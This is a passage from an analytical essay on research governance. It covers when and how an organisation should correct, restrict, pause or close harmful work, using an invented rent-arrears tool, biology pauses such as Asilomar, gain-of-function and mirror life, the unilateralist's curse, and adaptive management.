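The usual defence, that a committee has to decide whether to stop and can leave the exact size of the harm for later, is persuasive when any plausible size would lead to the same decision. If the institute would withdraw the tool for any rise above 2 points, it doesn't matter much whether the true figure is 4 or 7. But if charities gained so much from the tool that only a rise above 5 points justified withdrawing it, the exaggeration would cause the wrong decision. The defence also fails if the institute uses the inflated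 figure to estimate H, because this lowers the threshold for every later decision.

Tyson and colleagues suggest including data from earlier trials, which makes an extreme early result less influential. For the rent tool, studies of tenant screening in other cities could do this if landlords there behave in roughly the same way. The institute could also keep measuring refusals after it withdraws the tool. If refusals don't fall, and landlords aren't using downloaded copies, withdrawing the tool was probably a mistake and the institute can put it back. The CDC took a similar approach with RotaShield when it postponed vaccinations while the two larger studies continued.

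### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Research organisations can adopt a trial's discipline more easily than its statistics. A trial assigns treatments at random, so its groups differ only by chance, and boundaries such as O'Brien–Fleming limit errors due to chance. The institute has no randomised control group, because agencies chose for themselves whether to use the tool. More data would not remove the resulting bias, so a z of 2.96 can make the institute more confident than it should be.

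Trials also have a planned end, so a committee knows when half the data have arrived, but nobody knows how many people will eventually use a paper or a piece of software. The institute could set a limit, such as a year or 400 tracked uses, and apply boundaries within it. With only a handful of incidents, though, it would do better to estimate how much more likely each one is if the tool is harmful than if it isn't, and update its probability of harm as it did with the charities' reports. These estimates would be subjective, but an outside panel could challenge them.

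Some harms are so rare and so large that an organisation can't wait for one to happen before changing course. For example, a laboratory might publish a method for modifying viruses, with a gain of 1 from each use. If the method is dangerous, one use in 100,000 causes an outbreak with a harm of 1,000,000, so the average harm is 10 per use and the average net loss is 9. B is 1 and H is 9, so the threshold is again 10%, and the laboratory might start from the same 5% estimate as the institute.

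After 10,000 uses without an outbreak, the probability that the method is dangerous would fall only from 5% to 4.5%, because a dangerous method has about a 90% chance of producing the same record. Only an outbreak could quickly show whether the method is dangerous, and by then the laboratory would be too late to prevent it. The laboratory may also reasonably refuse to simply average a possible disaster against many small gains, in which case its threshold should be well below 10%.

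For work like this, the laboratory has to apply the threshold mainly before release, using expert judgement about what the method makes possible. After release, it can act on warning signs before anyone is harmed. For example, it could decide in advance to withdraw its technical support after one credible report of somebody trying, without a good reason, to use the method on a human virus. Most such reports might prove innocent, but stronger evidence might not arrive until there is an outbreak.

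## Choosing between correction, restriction, a pause and closure

When the evidence of harm reaches the action threshold, the housing institute has to choose a response. The table lists five in rough order of cost, using the rent tool as the example.

| Response | Cost | How easy it is to reverse | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A day's work | Easy, though false alarms use up trust | Make careful users more careful | Stop an agent who wants to refuse tenants |
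| Correct the output | Days or weeks of work | Easy | Remove a mistake from the current version | Reach everyone who read the old version |
| Restrict access | Some charities have to register, and others give up | Fairly easy | Cut letting agents off from the website | Disable downloaded copies |
| Pause the work | Months of lost benefit to charities | Easy at first, harder once staff leave | Prevent new releases while the institute learns more | Stop people using earlier releases |
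| Close the project | All its future benefits, and the team's skills | Hard | Prevent new releases for good | Stop a rival or recall a copy |

Responses further down the table cost more, but they are no better at undoing past harm. None of the five can delete copies already downloaded or give a refused family the flat. Whichever response it chose, the institute could also help those families, for example by paying a housing adviser to challenge refusals on their behalf.

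The right response depends on which step of the harm pathway the institute wants to interrupt. If caseworkers read a 30% risk as a certainty, they have misunderstood the tool, and a correction may be enough. Rewording the guide won't stop letting agents from refusing people with high scores, because those agents already understand the tool. If two responses would interrupt the same step, the institute should normally try the more reversible one first, because it may be wrong about the harm. The exception is when the harm would become permanent while the more reversible response was failing.

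### Correction

A correction helps only if the people who relied on the original hear about it and change what they did. Researchers, for example, go on citing papers that journals have retracted. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that journals had publicly retracted more than 60,000 papers by the end of January 2025. It also cites a trial in which Avenell and colleagues flagged 88 articles that cited retracted work and emailed their authors. Only 44 replied, and 11 made corrections.

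One correction for every eight articles is a poor result, especially as the trial covered systematic reviews and guidelines, which doctors use to choose treatments. Some of the other 77 articles may not have needed correcting, since removing one bad study from a review of forty may leave the conclusion unchanged. But readers of those articles can't tell whether the authors checked.

Huang and colleagues' own study is much larger and harder to interpret. They matched 39,449 retracted papers to a citation database and looked at the papers that cited them, using only citing papers published by 2013 so that they could follow each for ten years. They compared each citing paper's citations with the average for papers in the same journal and field at about the same time, and called any shortfall "harm". The word is misleading outside academia, because the study measures lost citations, not injury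 to people. A paper that led doctors to a useless treatment would count as harmless if it received at least the average number of citations.

The median shortfall was about 11% in the second year and 40% in the tenth. Papers linked to a retracted one only through a chain of six citations had a larger median shortfall, 42% to 47% in the first four years. Huang and colleagues conclude that retracted papers do more damage as time passes and as the link becomes harder to see.

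A more ordinary explanation fits these figures about as well. In most journals, a few heavily cited papers pull up the average, so the median paper falls below it whether or not it cites retracted work. Huang and colleagues compare each citing paper with that average and do not include a separate group of papers with no link to a retraction. A chain of six citations also probably takes in a large part of the scientific literature, so the 42% to 47% may mostly describe ordinary papers. Results also varied widely between papers, and in the second year a quarter of those that directly cited retracted work received at least 69% more citations than the average.

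The small trial is therefore more useful to the institute than the huge database. It suggests that telling people about a mistake, even by personal email, produces few corrections. The institute has an advantage over a journal because its registered users have given it their addresses. If the institute finds that a coding error gave some households scores that were too low, it should tell each council which applications to reopen, ask for a reply by a set date, and telephone the councils that don't answer. A notice on the website would mainly reach people about to use the tool again, so it would do little for the families that councils had already turned down.

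### Restriction

Restricting access means deciding who may use an output and on what terms. The institute could give access only to councils and charities, require them to keep scores confidential, or show a score only for households that have asked for help. These measures would not affect code that people have already downloaded. The best the institute can do about those copies is stop publishing updates. Their scores would then become less accurate each year as the data aged, but a landlord might not notice, or might keep using them anyway.

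Restriction also requires a system for giving access to the right people, which is difficult to build in a hurry. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. An American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Public-health laboratories in countries with bird flu had good reason to see those details, but no system existed for sending the full papers only to them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. The board then reviewed revised papers and withdrew its objection, and both papers appeared in full that year.

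The board might have changed its mind anyway, since the revised papers made the risks and benefits clearer. But the restriction was never a real alternative to publishing or suppressing the work, because nobody could administer it. An organisation that may want to restrict an output later should set up registration before releasing it, even if registration seems unnecessary at the time.

### What a pause is worth

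Each day of a pause has a downside, so a pause has to bring a benefit that acting at once would not. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that this benefit can be information. They considered decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Someone who waits can still develop the land next year, but developed land can't be restored if it turns out to have been worth more wild. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of delaying an irreversible act that comes from what is learned during the delay.

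Suppose the institute has built a second version of the rent tool and will release it as code that it cannot recall. Staff think the release has a 90% chance of a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 60. A six-month delay would reduce the gain to 9, because charities would go without the new version during that time, but the possible loss would stay at 60. During the delay, the institute could run a test that might reveal whether the tool is harmful. If the test showed harm, the institute would cancel the release, for a result of zero.

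| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 3.0 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 60 | 2.1 |
| Wait, with a test that catches half of harmful cases | 0.9 × 9 − 0.05 × 60 | 5.1 |
| Wait, with a test that catches all harmful cases | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |

The test in these calculations never raises a false alarm. If the institute learns nothing by waiting, it loses 0.9, the difference between 3.0 and 2.1. The quasi-option value is the amount the test adds to the 2.1. It is 3 if the test catches half of the harmful cases and 6 if it catches them all. The pause is worthwhile if this value exceeds 0.9, so it would break even with a test that caught 15% of harmful cases.

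If the institute had followed the action threshold, it would have released at once. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 60, the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%, and the probability of harm is lower, at 10%. But the rule leaves out the option of a temporary pause.

False alarms and long delays both make a pause less attractive. If the test that catches half of harmful cases also wrongly flagged more than about a quarter of harmless tools, the institute would do better to release now. Suppose instead that every further six months reduced the gain by another 1. A pause for the same test would still be worth 3.3 if the test took 18 months, slightly more than releasing at the start, but only 2.4 if it took two years. An organisation that begins a pause should therefore write down what it expects to learn, by when, and which result would change its decision. If it would release the tool whatever the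 test showed, the pause would only delay the release.

The argument also depends on the release being irreversible. Suppose the institute ran the new version only on its own server, and could detect harm and shut the tool down after losing 5 instead of 60. Releasing now would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5, which is more than waiting even for a perfect test. A pause makes most sense for outputs that nobody can withdraw, but when the institute can control and monitor an output this well, it learns more from a restricted release than from a pause and gives up less expected value.

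Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A family evicted in March because its council didn't have the new version gains nothing from the release in September. The calculation includes the harm to such families in the fall from 10 to 9, and someone who thought that fall was too small could reach the opposite result.

### Three cases in biology

Biologists have several times stopped research because of its possible dangers. The cases differ in what prompted them, how much research they covered and especially how they ended. The table lists the three stages of the influenza case separately.

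| Case | Trigger | Scope | What people learned | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A new ability to join DNA from different species | Certain experiments, by voluntary agreement | How to match precautions to estimated risk | With safety guidelines |
| Influenza, 2012–13 | The two H5N1 studies in ferrets | Similar H5N1 work, by voluntary agreement | Little about the hazard, but governments had time to write rules | Researchers resumed where their government had set conditions |
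| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014–17 | Accidents in American government laboratories | Federal funding in the United States | That a small subset of studies seemed to need extra oversight | With case-by-case review |
| All dangerous gain-of-function research, from 2025 | A presidential order | Federal funding in the United States | Officials settled a new definition | With a ban on some work, while other work was still paused in November 2026 |
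| Mirror life, from 2024 | An assessment by researchers in the field | The creation of mirror organisms | Most of the learning came before the call to stop | No end planned |

**Recombinant DNA.** The first case began at a conference in 1973, where biologists heard that colleagues could combine DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes what followed. Worried participants wrote to the heads of the American academies of science and medicine. Paul Berg, whose laboratory had done some of the original work, then led a second letter asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" some experiments until they could hold an international meeting. Nobody had been hurt, and the scientists thought direct harm unlikely. Berg acknowledged that researchers would have to postpone or abandon some worthwhile experiments. As far as anyone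 can tell, researchers everywhere complied.

The meeting took place in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. After three days, the participants agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep deferring the most worrying ones, such as those using DNA from dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, based its 1976 guidelines on their recommendations. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace those guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research.

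The pause produced hardly any new data on the hazard. Berg later recalled that nobody had evidence that the experiments were dangerous or that they were safe. But the scientists gained a way to sort experiments, so that most could resume under suitable precautions while a few waited. Sorting can provide as much quasi-option value as a test, and it can justify a delay if it separates even some of the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

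Asilomar has been criticised for who attended. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and notes that the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The biologists may have been trying to head off stricter rules from outside. They treated the problem as a technical one, which they were well placed to solve, and left discussion of the research's purposes to others. People working on nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI have nevertheless taken Asilomar as a model.

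*Gain-of-function research* makes an infectious agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, usually to predict how it might evolve or to prepare vaccines. In January 2012, during the dispute over two papers on H5N1 influenza, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work on H5N1. The pause lasted until January 2013, when they said that researchers could resume in countries that had decided on safety conditions.

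The American government began a second pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and bird flu. It withheld new funding from research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. Its advisers concluded in 2016 that gain-of-function studies varied widely and that only a small subset needed extra oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for that subset. As at Asilomar, people had learned how to classify the research, but they could have learned little about the hazard by experiment because they had stopped the experiments that might have revealed it.

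A third pause began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research on any pathogen. NIH announced its first steps in its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 7 May. According to the University of Maine's summary of NIH's instructions, the agency would end support for such projects in "countries of concern" or in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in force.

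The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year to appear and is dated 20 July 2026. It replaced the review system of 2017 and a broader policy of 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, if the result could seriously damage society. Research that might fall within this definition can receive funding only after a review body confirms that it does not. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work.

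The pause has therefore become permanent closure for the prohibited research, while the borderline research remains paused. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have published their guidance, due within 120 days, and set up the review body, due within 90. The 120 days ended on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to the middle of that month, still described the borderline projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. Some of these projects had been waiting for a year and a half by then.

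Other research organisations could copy the policy's rules for work already under way. Researchers must keep assessing their work after it has been funded, and if an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. But the researcher who wants to do a project makes the first judgement about it. The U.S. Government allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, and a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work could lose federal funding for up to five years. This penalty may make researchers more careful, but it may also discourage them from reporting problems they should have noticed earlier.

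**Mirror life.** Proteins, DNA and many other molecules in living things could in principle exist in a mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right, but all known life uses the same forms. Some biologists hoped to build bacteria entirely from the mirror-image forms, to understand how life works and to make useful molecules that the body would break down slowly. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and few natural predators could eat them, so they might spread widely through people, animals and plants.

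Some of the scientists who wrote the warning, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had themselves been working towards making a mirror bacterium. Their warning carries more weight than one from outsiders would, because they were giving up a project they had wanted to pursue. That doesn't prove them right, and nobody can check directly how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one.

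Following the call meant giving up little. Its authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so no company or patient depended on them. The proposed ban also excluded individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks, and the American policy of July 2026 went further by barring federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson welcomes this restriction as in line with what many of the *Science* authors wanted. The restriction appears in a footnote and, like the rest of the policy, applies only to American funding.

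The mirror life case suggests that closure need not be the most disruptive response, because an organisation that has only a plan loses little by dropping it. Similarly, while the institute was still choosing what the rent tool would predict, switching from individual households to neighbourhoods would have taken an afternoon's discussion.

### Objections to stopping

The most common objection is that people lose the benefits of the research. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the 2026 policy would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer the government to spend money on safer facilities and training. ASM speaks for people whose grants are at stake, but the loss may still be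 real. It is difficult to measure because nobody can count the vaccines that a cancelled project would have led to.

The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, which should reduce the loss, though how much depends on which projects officials allow. According to a news report quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will support. A researcher who can't tell whether a project is allowed may drop it to be safe, so a vague restriction can lead to more lost research than a strict one. The recombinant DNA guidelines were better in this respect because they specified which experiments needed which precautions.

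A second worry is that rivals will continue the research. The American policy covers only institutions and researchers that receive federal money. Those institutions must also report each year on any privately funded work of the same kind, but companies without federal funding are only encouraged to adopt similar safeguards. The U.S. Government concedes that stopping such research everywhere in the country would need new legislation, and it has no power to stop it abroad.

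If a rival is six months behind, stopping can only delay the harm, although in the invented case the delay would still have spared 240 families a refusal. The delay might also give charities time to prepare, or stopping might persuade the rival to change its product. This objection to stopping is weakest when the work needs large teams and public grants, as creating mirror bacteria would, because a few funders could stop nearly everyone. It is much stronger for software that two graduates could write over a summer.

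Stopping can also draw attention to the hazard. The attempt to remove details from the H5N1 papers brought them far more attention than most ferret studies receive. The mirror-life scientists knowingly accepted this risk when they published a long technical report alongside their article. Their choice was reasonable because creating a mirror bacterium would take skilled people years of work and a lot of money. Publicity could reach the funders who might stop the project, while very few readers could use it to do harm. If one person could exploit a hazard within a week, it would be safer to privately approach the people who can fix the problem.

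A press release warning that landlords could use the rent tool's scores to reject tenants would also advertise the tool to landlords. The institute could first restrict the website and explain its reasons to the councils and charities that use it. But it should tell the public soon afterwards, because families can only challenge a score if they know it exists.

### The unilateralist's curse

Pausing may make no difference, because any other group with the same result can still publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If several groups can each release something on their own, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm, the most optimistic group determines whether it is released. This can happen even if no group is reckless or selfish, because every group makes some error in its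 estimate, and the one that publishes is likely to be the one whose error most favoured release.

Suppose five institutes have each built a tool like the invented one. Releasing it would do net harm, with a true value of −5, but none of them knows that. Each makes an estimate that is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. Any one institute then has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be good. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%.

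The table compares this with other ways of deciding. Its last column shows what would happen if the tool were beneficial, with a true value of 5, because a rule that prevented every release would be useless.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful tool (−5) | Chance of releasing a beneficial tool (+5) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one institute may release | 84% | Over 99% |
| Any one may release, but only if its estimate is above 10 | 29% | 84% |
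| At least three of the five must agree | 17% | 83% |
| They average their estimates and release if the result is positive | 13% | 87% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 16% |

The remedies that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose correspond roughly to the middle rows. Groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which at its best works like averaging. A group that can't talk to the others, perhaps because doing so would reveal the hazard, can discount its own optimism. It should consider that others may not have published because they looked at the same result and decided against it. Or each group can defer to a majority or to an authority they all accept, even if it privately disagrees. Bostrom and his co-authors call the general idea a principle of conformity.

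Averaging does best in the table because it uses the most information. In a vote, an institute that thinks the tool slightly useful cancels out one that thinks it disastrous, whereas an average takes account of the size of each estimate. But averaging requires the institutes to report honestly, and one that badly wanted to publish could exaggerate its estimate. A vote limits how much any one institute can distort the result.

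A drawback of the principle is that people who broke with their colleagues have sometimes been right. A scientist who discovers that a product is poisoning people should not keep quiet just because four colleagues prefer to. The curse is a reason for her to check her evidence and ask what the others know. If they have a financial interest in silence, or haven't seen her data, their disagreement is weak evidence that she is wrong.

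The final row of the table shows the opposite error. If every group has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and five institutes would block a beneficial tool 84% of the time. The same can happen to research that must satisfy a long series of reviewers. Under the American policy of 2026, a borderline proposal passes through the researcher, a committee at the researcher's institution, the national review body and the funding agency. The review body only makes a recommendation, and the reviewers see much of the same evidence, so their errors won't be independent, as they are in the table. But the more reviewers who can stop a project, the more good projects they will stop. Having so many reviewers may be justified for research that could start a pandemic, but it would be excessive for a map of empty homes.

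The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA held partly because the field was small. Berg and his colleagues knew most of the people who could do the experiments and could invite them to one meeting. As more groups become able to do an experiment, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises quickly. With ten institutes instead of five, the first figure in the table would be 98%. An agreement to share evidence or to vote is therefore worth making early, and each group is also more likely to sign before it has a result to publish.

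No rule for combining judgements removes an error that all the groups share. The figures depend on each institute being right on average and on their mistakes being unrelated. Five housing institutes, each hoping that its tool will save people from eviction, may all be too optimistic about how landlords will behave. Their average would then be too optimistic as well. In the same way, a meeting of 150 molecular biologists could agree on containment without ever discussing biological warfare. A tenants' union would probably know less than the institutes about predicting arrears, but it would make different mistakes, which is a good reason to give it a vote.

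## Keeping research priorities open to change

Restricting the rent tool would limit one harm, but the housing institute would still have to decide what to study next. The tool's developers will probably propose a safer tool, because they know how to build tools. The institute might do more good by studying how landlords misuse predictions, or why emergency aid arrives late. To find out, it needs evidence about work it isn't doing yet, and it needs money and staff it can reassign if that evidence favours a change.

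### Adaptive management

Fisheries managers have long had this problem, since they must set catch limits every year without knowing how the fish will respond. In the 1970s the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed *adaptive management*, in which managers act, monitor the result and revise the action, so that they also learn from their decisions. They set it out in books published in 1978 and 1986. In *Adaptive management*, Rist traces the idea to a growing awareness of how uncertain such decisions were, and to frustration with attempts to predict their results with models.

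Adaptive managers begin by stating rival explanations, or models, that predict different results from the same action. They act, monitor a result that the models predict differently, and revise their confidence in each model before acting again. In *Appraising Adaptive Management*, Lee (1999) places this method between laboratory experiments and trial and error. Laboratory researchers can control conditions and repeat their observations, though their findings may apply only narrowly. People using trial and error look for whatever solves the immediate problem. Adaptive managers monitor systematically so that they notice surprises, but Lee warns that they may not learn enough in time to predict or control what happens.

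In the passive form of the method, managers follow the best current model and update it as results come in. In the active form, they choose actions partly to learn from the results, even if another action looks slightly better in the short run.

A fishery on Australia's North West Shelf shows the difference. After years of trawling by foreign fleets, the valuable snappers and emperors had become scarcer, while less valuable fish such as threadfin bream had become more common. Keith Sainsbury of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and his colleagues considered several explanations. Each kind of fish might be responding to fishing in its own way, one kind might be suppressing another, or the nets might be tearing up the sponges and other seabed growth among which snappers and emperors live. If the nets were destroying habitat, reducing the trawl catch would not be enough, because the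 valuable fish would recover only where trawling stopped.

In the mid-1980s the managers closed one zone of the shelf to trawlers, closed another about two years later and left a third open. A passive manager would have picked the most likely explanation and applied one policy to the whole shelf, and could not have told whether any rise in fish numbers came from the policy or from a run of good years. Snappers and emperors became more plentiful in the zone that closed first and declined in the one that stayed open. Small seabed growth also returned where trawling had stopped, although large sponges recovered very slowly. These results favoured the habitat explanation, and the managers went on to restrict trawling and allow fishing with traps, which does less damage to the seabed. With only three zones, some local difference might still explain part of the result.

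The rent institute could use the active form to choose its next programme. Suppose it has two rival models of why families lose their homes despite emergency aid. Either councils don't know early enough who is in trouble, or they know but pay too late. Staff give the first model a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. The table shows how many evictions each programme would prevent in a year if the institute applied it in every town.

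| Programme | If councils lack warning (60%) | If councils pay too late (40%) | Expected evictions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Faster payments | 40 | 90 | 60 |

On current beliefs, better predictions are the best choice and would prevent an expected 68 evictions a year, or 340 over five years. If the institute instead ran each programme in half the towns for the first year, it would prevent an expected 64 that year, 4 fewer. But if the comparison showed which model was right, the institute could use the better programme everywhere for the next four years and prevent an expected 96 a year (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90), bringing the five-year total to 448.

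One year's comparison may be inconclusive, but the split would be worthwhile even if the comparison had a one in twenty chance of success, because it gives up only 4 prevented evictions for a possible gain of 112. The institute could also learn something from the passive approach, but if rents alone change the number of evictions by a hundred or two each year, it could not distinguish a programme that prevented 100 from one that prevented 20. Comparing towns within the same year reduces this problem because they mostly share the same changes in rents.

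### Why most attempts failed

The calculation leaves out the cost of monitoring, and real attempts have often failed because of it. In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed in the sense that nobody carried out an experimental programme. Walters traced most of the failures to three problems in the institutions responsible. They lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that a large experiment needs, their decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody was prepared to do the hard work of planning and running something new.

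Some attempts had gone wrong even earlier, at the planning stage. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reported that many planning exercises had produced neither useful models for comparing policies nor good plans for experiments. For example, modellers had struggled to connect rapid changes in water flow with slower changes in the wider ecosystem.

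Walters helped invent the method, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures, but by his strict standard, a project that monitored its results and changed course without a deliberate experiment would have counted as a failure. A later review, *Adaptive management of biological systems*, used a different standard, and its findings were hardly more encouraging. It covered 61 articles describing 54 projects, and only 13 of the projects had published monitoring data to support them. According to the review, researchers also use the term "adaptive management" far too freely.

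A legal duty doesn't guarantee monitoring either. California's Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to evaluating marine protected areas, and many interested people helped choose their locations. But Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, says there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out which areas were working. He was commenting on a very successful project in which the people affected took part in an active test of policy. Participation seems to help, but monitoring still needs funding.

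This is a reason for the rent institute to set aside its monitoring budget before it funds either programme. The director would also have to tell funders that she is 60% confident in a programme, even though a rival applicant may claim to be certain.

### When a change is worth its cost

Even when the institute knows that another programme would be better, changing to it may not be worthwhile. The *switching cost* is what is lost in time, money and skill when a research programme is replaced by another. If G is the yearly gain from changing, T the number of years left in which to enjoy it, and C the switching cost, the institute should change when

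G × T > C

Suppose research on how landlords misuse predictions is worth 8 a year and further tool development is worth 5, so switching to the research gains 3 a year. The switch also causes a one-off loss of 6. Of this, 4 is output lost during the new programme's first six months, while staff learn the work. Retraining accounts for another 1, and abandoning half-finished data accounts for the remaining 1.

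| Years left | Net gain if changing costs 6 | Net gain if changing costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 |

The institute would break even two years after changing programmes, so it should change if the new programme will keep its advantage for longer than that. Halving the cost of changing would reduce the period to one year. How long the advantage lasts might depend on a grant or a lease, or on how soon landlords switch to another method of choosing tenants.

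The result depends on how well the institute can estimate the value of work it has never done. If misuse research turned out to be worth 6.5 a year instead of 8, the gain would be 1.5 a year and the institute would take four years to break even. The formula leaves out what the institute has already spent on the tool, because choosing a different programme now wouldn't recover that money.

### Making change cheaper

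An organisation can reduce the switching cost before it needs to switch, although each way of doing so has a price.

Reusable methods save the most time when the new question needs the same kind of evidence. If the institute already has general code for linking tenancy records and a standard interview for caseworkers, within weeks it can adapt both to study misuse. But an interview designed to suit every project will seldom include the awkward, specific question that only one project needs.

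Short funding commitments also help, because the institute can let a two-year grant run out more easily than it can break a six-year one. But some questions take longer than two years to answer. A study of how eviction affects children's exam results has to wait for the children to sit the exams, and researchers on short contracts will avoid it. They will also spend more time applying for money.

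Suppose the institute keeps a tenth of its budget unallocated. While the main programme is worth 5 a year, the institute loses about 0.5 a year in work not done. If the reserve lets a small team start the new programme before the old one closes, it saves 2 at each change. That saving covers the loss only if the institute changes programme at least once every four years. In a field that moves too slowly for that, the reserve would lose more than it saves.

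Broadly trained staff, such as a statistician who has also interviewed tenants, need less retraining to move between programmes. But that statistician has probably published less on arrears models than a colleague who has studied only those for ten years, and the institute needs the colleague's expertise for some problems. A sensible compromise is to have a few specialists in subjects that will matter under any likely programme, such as housing law, and generalists elsewhere.

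Together these measures could plausibly halve the rent institute's cost, to 3. The missing work would cost 2 if the new programme were running after three months instead of six. Retraining and the data that can't be reused might cost 0.5 each. The measures matter most to small organisations that may have to move nearly everyone at once, as MIRI, an American AI research institute, has had to do when changing its programme.

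### A margin against constant reversal

Flexible organisations run the opposite risk of changing too often. Suppose two programmes are equally good, but nobody knows this, and each annual review estimates the difference between them with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2. If the institute switched whenever the other programme looked better, it would switch at half its reviews, or about five times in ten years. It would lose 30, the equivalent of six years of tool development, and gain nothing.

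The switching rule already provides some protection against switching because of chance. If the institute plans three years ahead, a switching cost of 6 means that it switches only when the other programme looks better by more than 2 a year. Chance alone would produce such an estimate at about 16% of reviews, or 1.6 times in ten years. Requiring a difference of 3 would reduce this to about 0.7 times.

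The margin also delays changes that the institute should make. If misuse research really is better by 3 a year, a margin of 2 would allow the change at 69% of reviews, and a margin of 3 at only half of them. Raising the margin from 2 to 3 would therefore lengthen the average wait from about one and a half reviews to two. This delay is worth accepting to avoid pointless changes when the institute's estimates are poor and changing is expensive.

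The higher bar should apply only to changes of programme. If the evidence of a tool's harm has reached the institute's action threshold, the institute should restrict the tool at once, even though it may take another year to decide whether to stop developing such tools. Otherwise a rule meant to prevent wavering between programmes would keep a harmful tool in unrestricted use.

### Looking for new priorities

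An annual comparison helps little if it leaves out the best alternative. *Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could change what is worth studying. The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues have published a horizon scan every year since 2010. Participants suggest little-known issues, score them privately, discuss the leading candidates and score them again to select about fifteen. A decade later, the organisers reviewed their first list and judged that some topics, including microplastic pollution, had become major concerns, while a few had never emerged. They were assessing their own work, and the review could not show how many important issues the first scan had missed.

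The rent institute could run a smaller version in an afternoon. It would need to invite people who see different parts of the housing market, such as a debt adviser, a tenants' union organiser and someone who sells software to letting agents. The software seller might be the only one who knew that an insurer was about to offer landlords a discount for screening applicants by predicted arrears.

Most of the possibilities a scan finds don't justify doing anything yet. For those, the institute can write *signposts*, which are events or measurements, chosen in advance, that would show that an assumption behind the current plan is failing. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, included signposts in a planning method they published in 1993. Unlike the indicators in the institute's register, which show whether someone is being hurt, signposts show whether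 the research programme still makes sense. Each signpost should have a planned response, as in this invented list.

| Assumption | Signpost | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Councils need better predictions | Three of ten councils say they have more referrals than they can pay | Start a study of payment delays, using the reserve |
| No company sells an equivalent tool | A letting-software firm advertises arrears scores | Move two researchers to misuse research within a month |
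| Landlords may lawfully screen by predicted arrears | The government proposes to ban it | Delay new misuse research until the rules are clear |

Planning the response in advance avoids the usual delay of putting the advertisement on the agenda for the next quarterly meeting and commissioning a paper on its implications. But nothing will happen unless someone has the authority to move the two researchers. A signpost also covers only changes that somebody has thought of, so the institute still needs the annual scan.

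### Stage gates and the SPICE balloon

A *stage gate* is a scheduled point in a project at which funding stops unless a panel agrees that the work meets stated conditions. A signpost, by contrast, may never appear. British research funders tried a stage gate on a project in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming.

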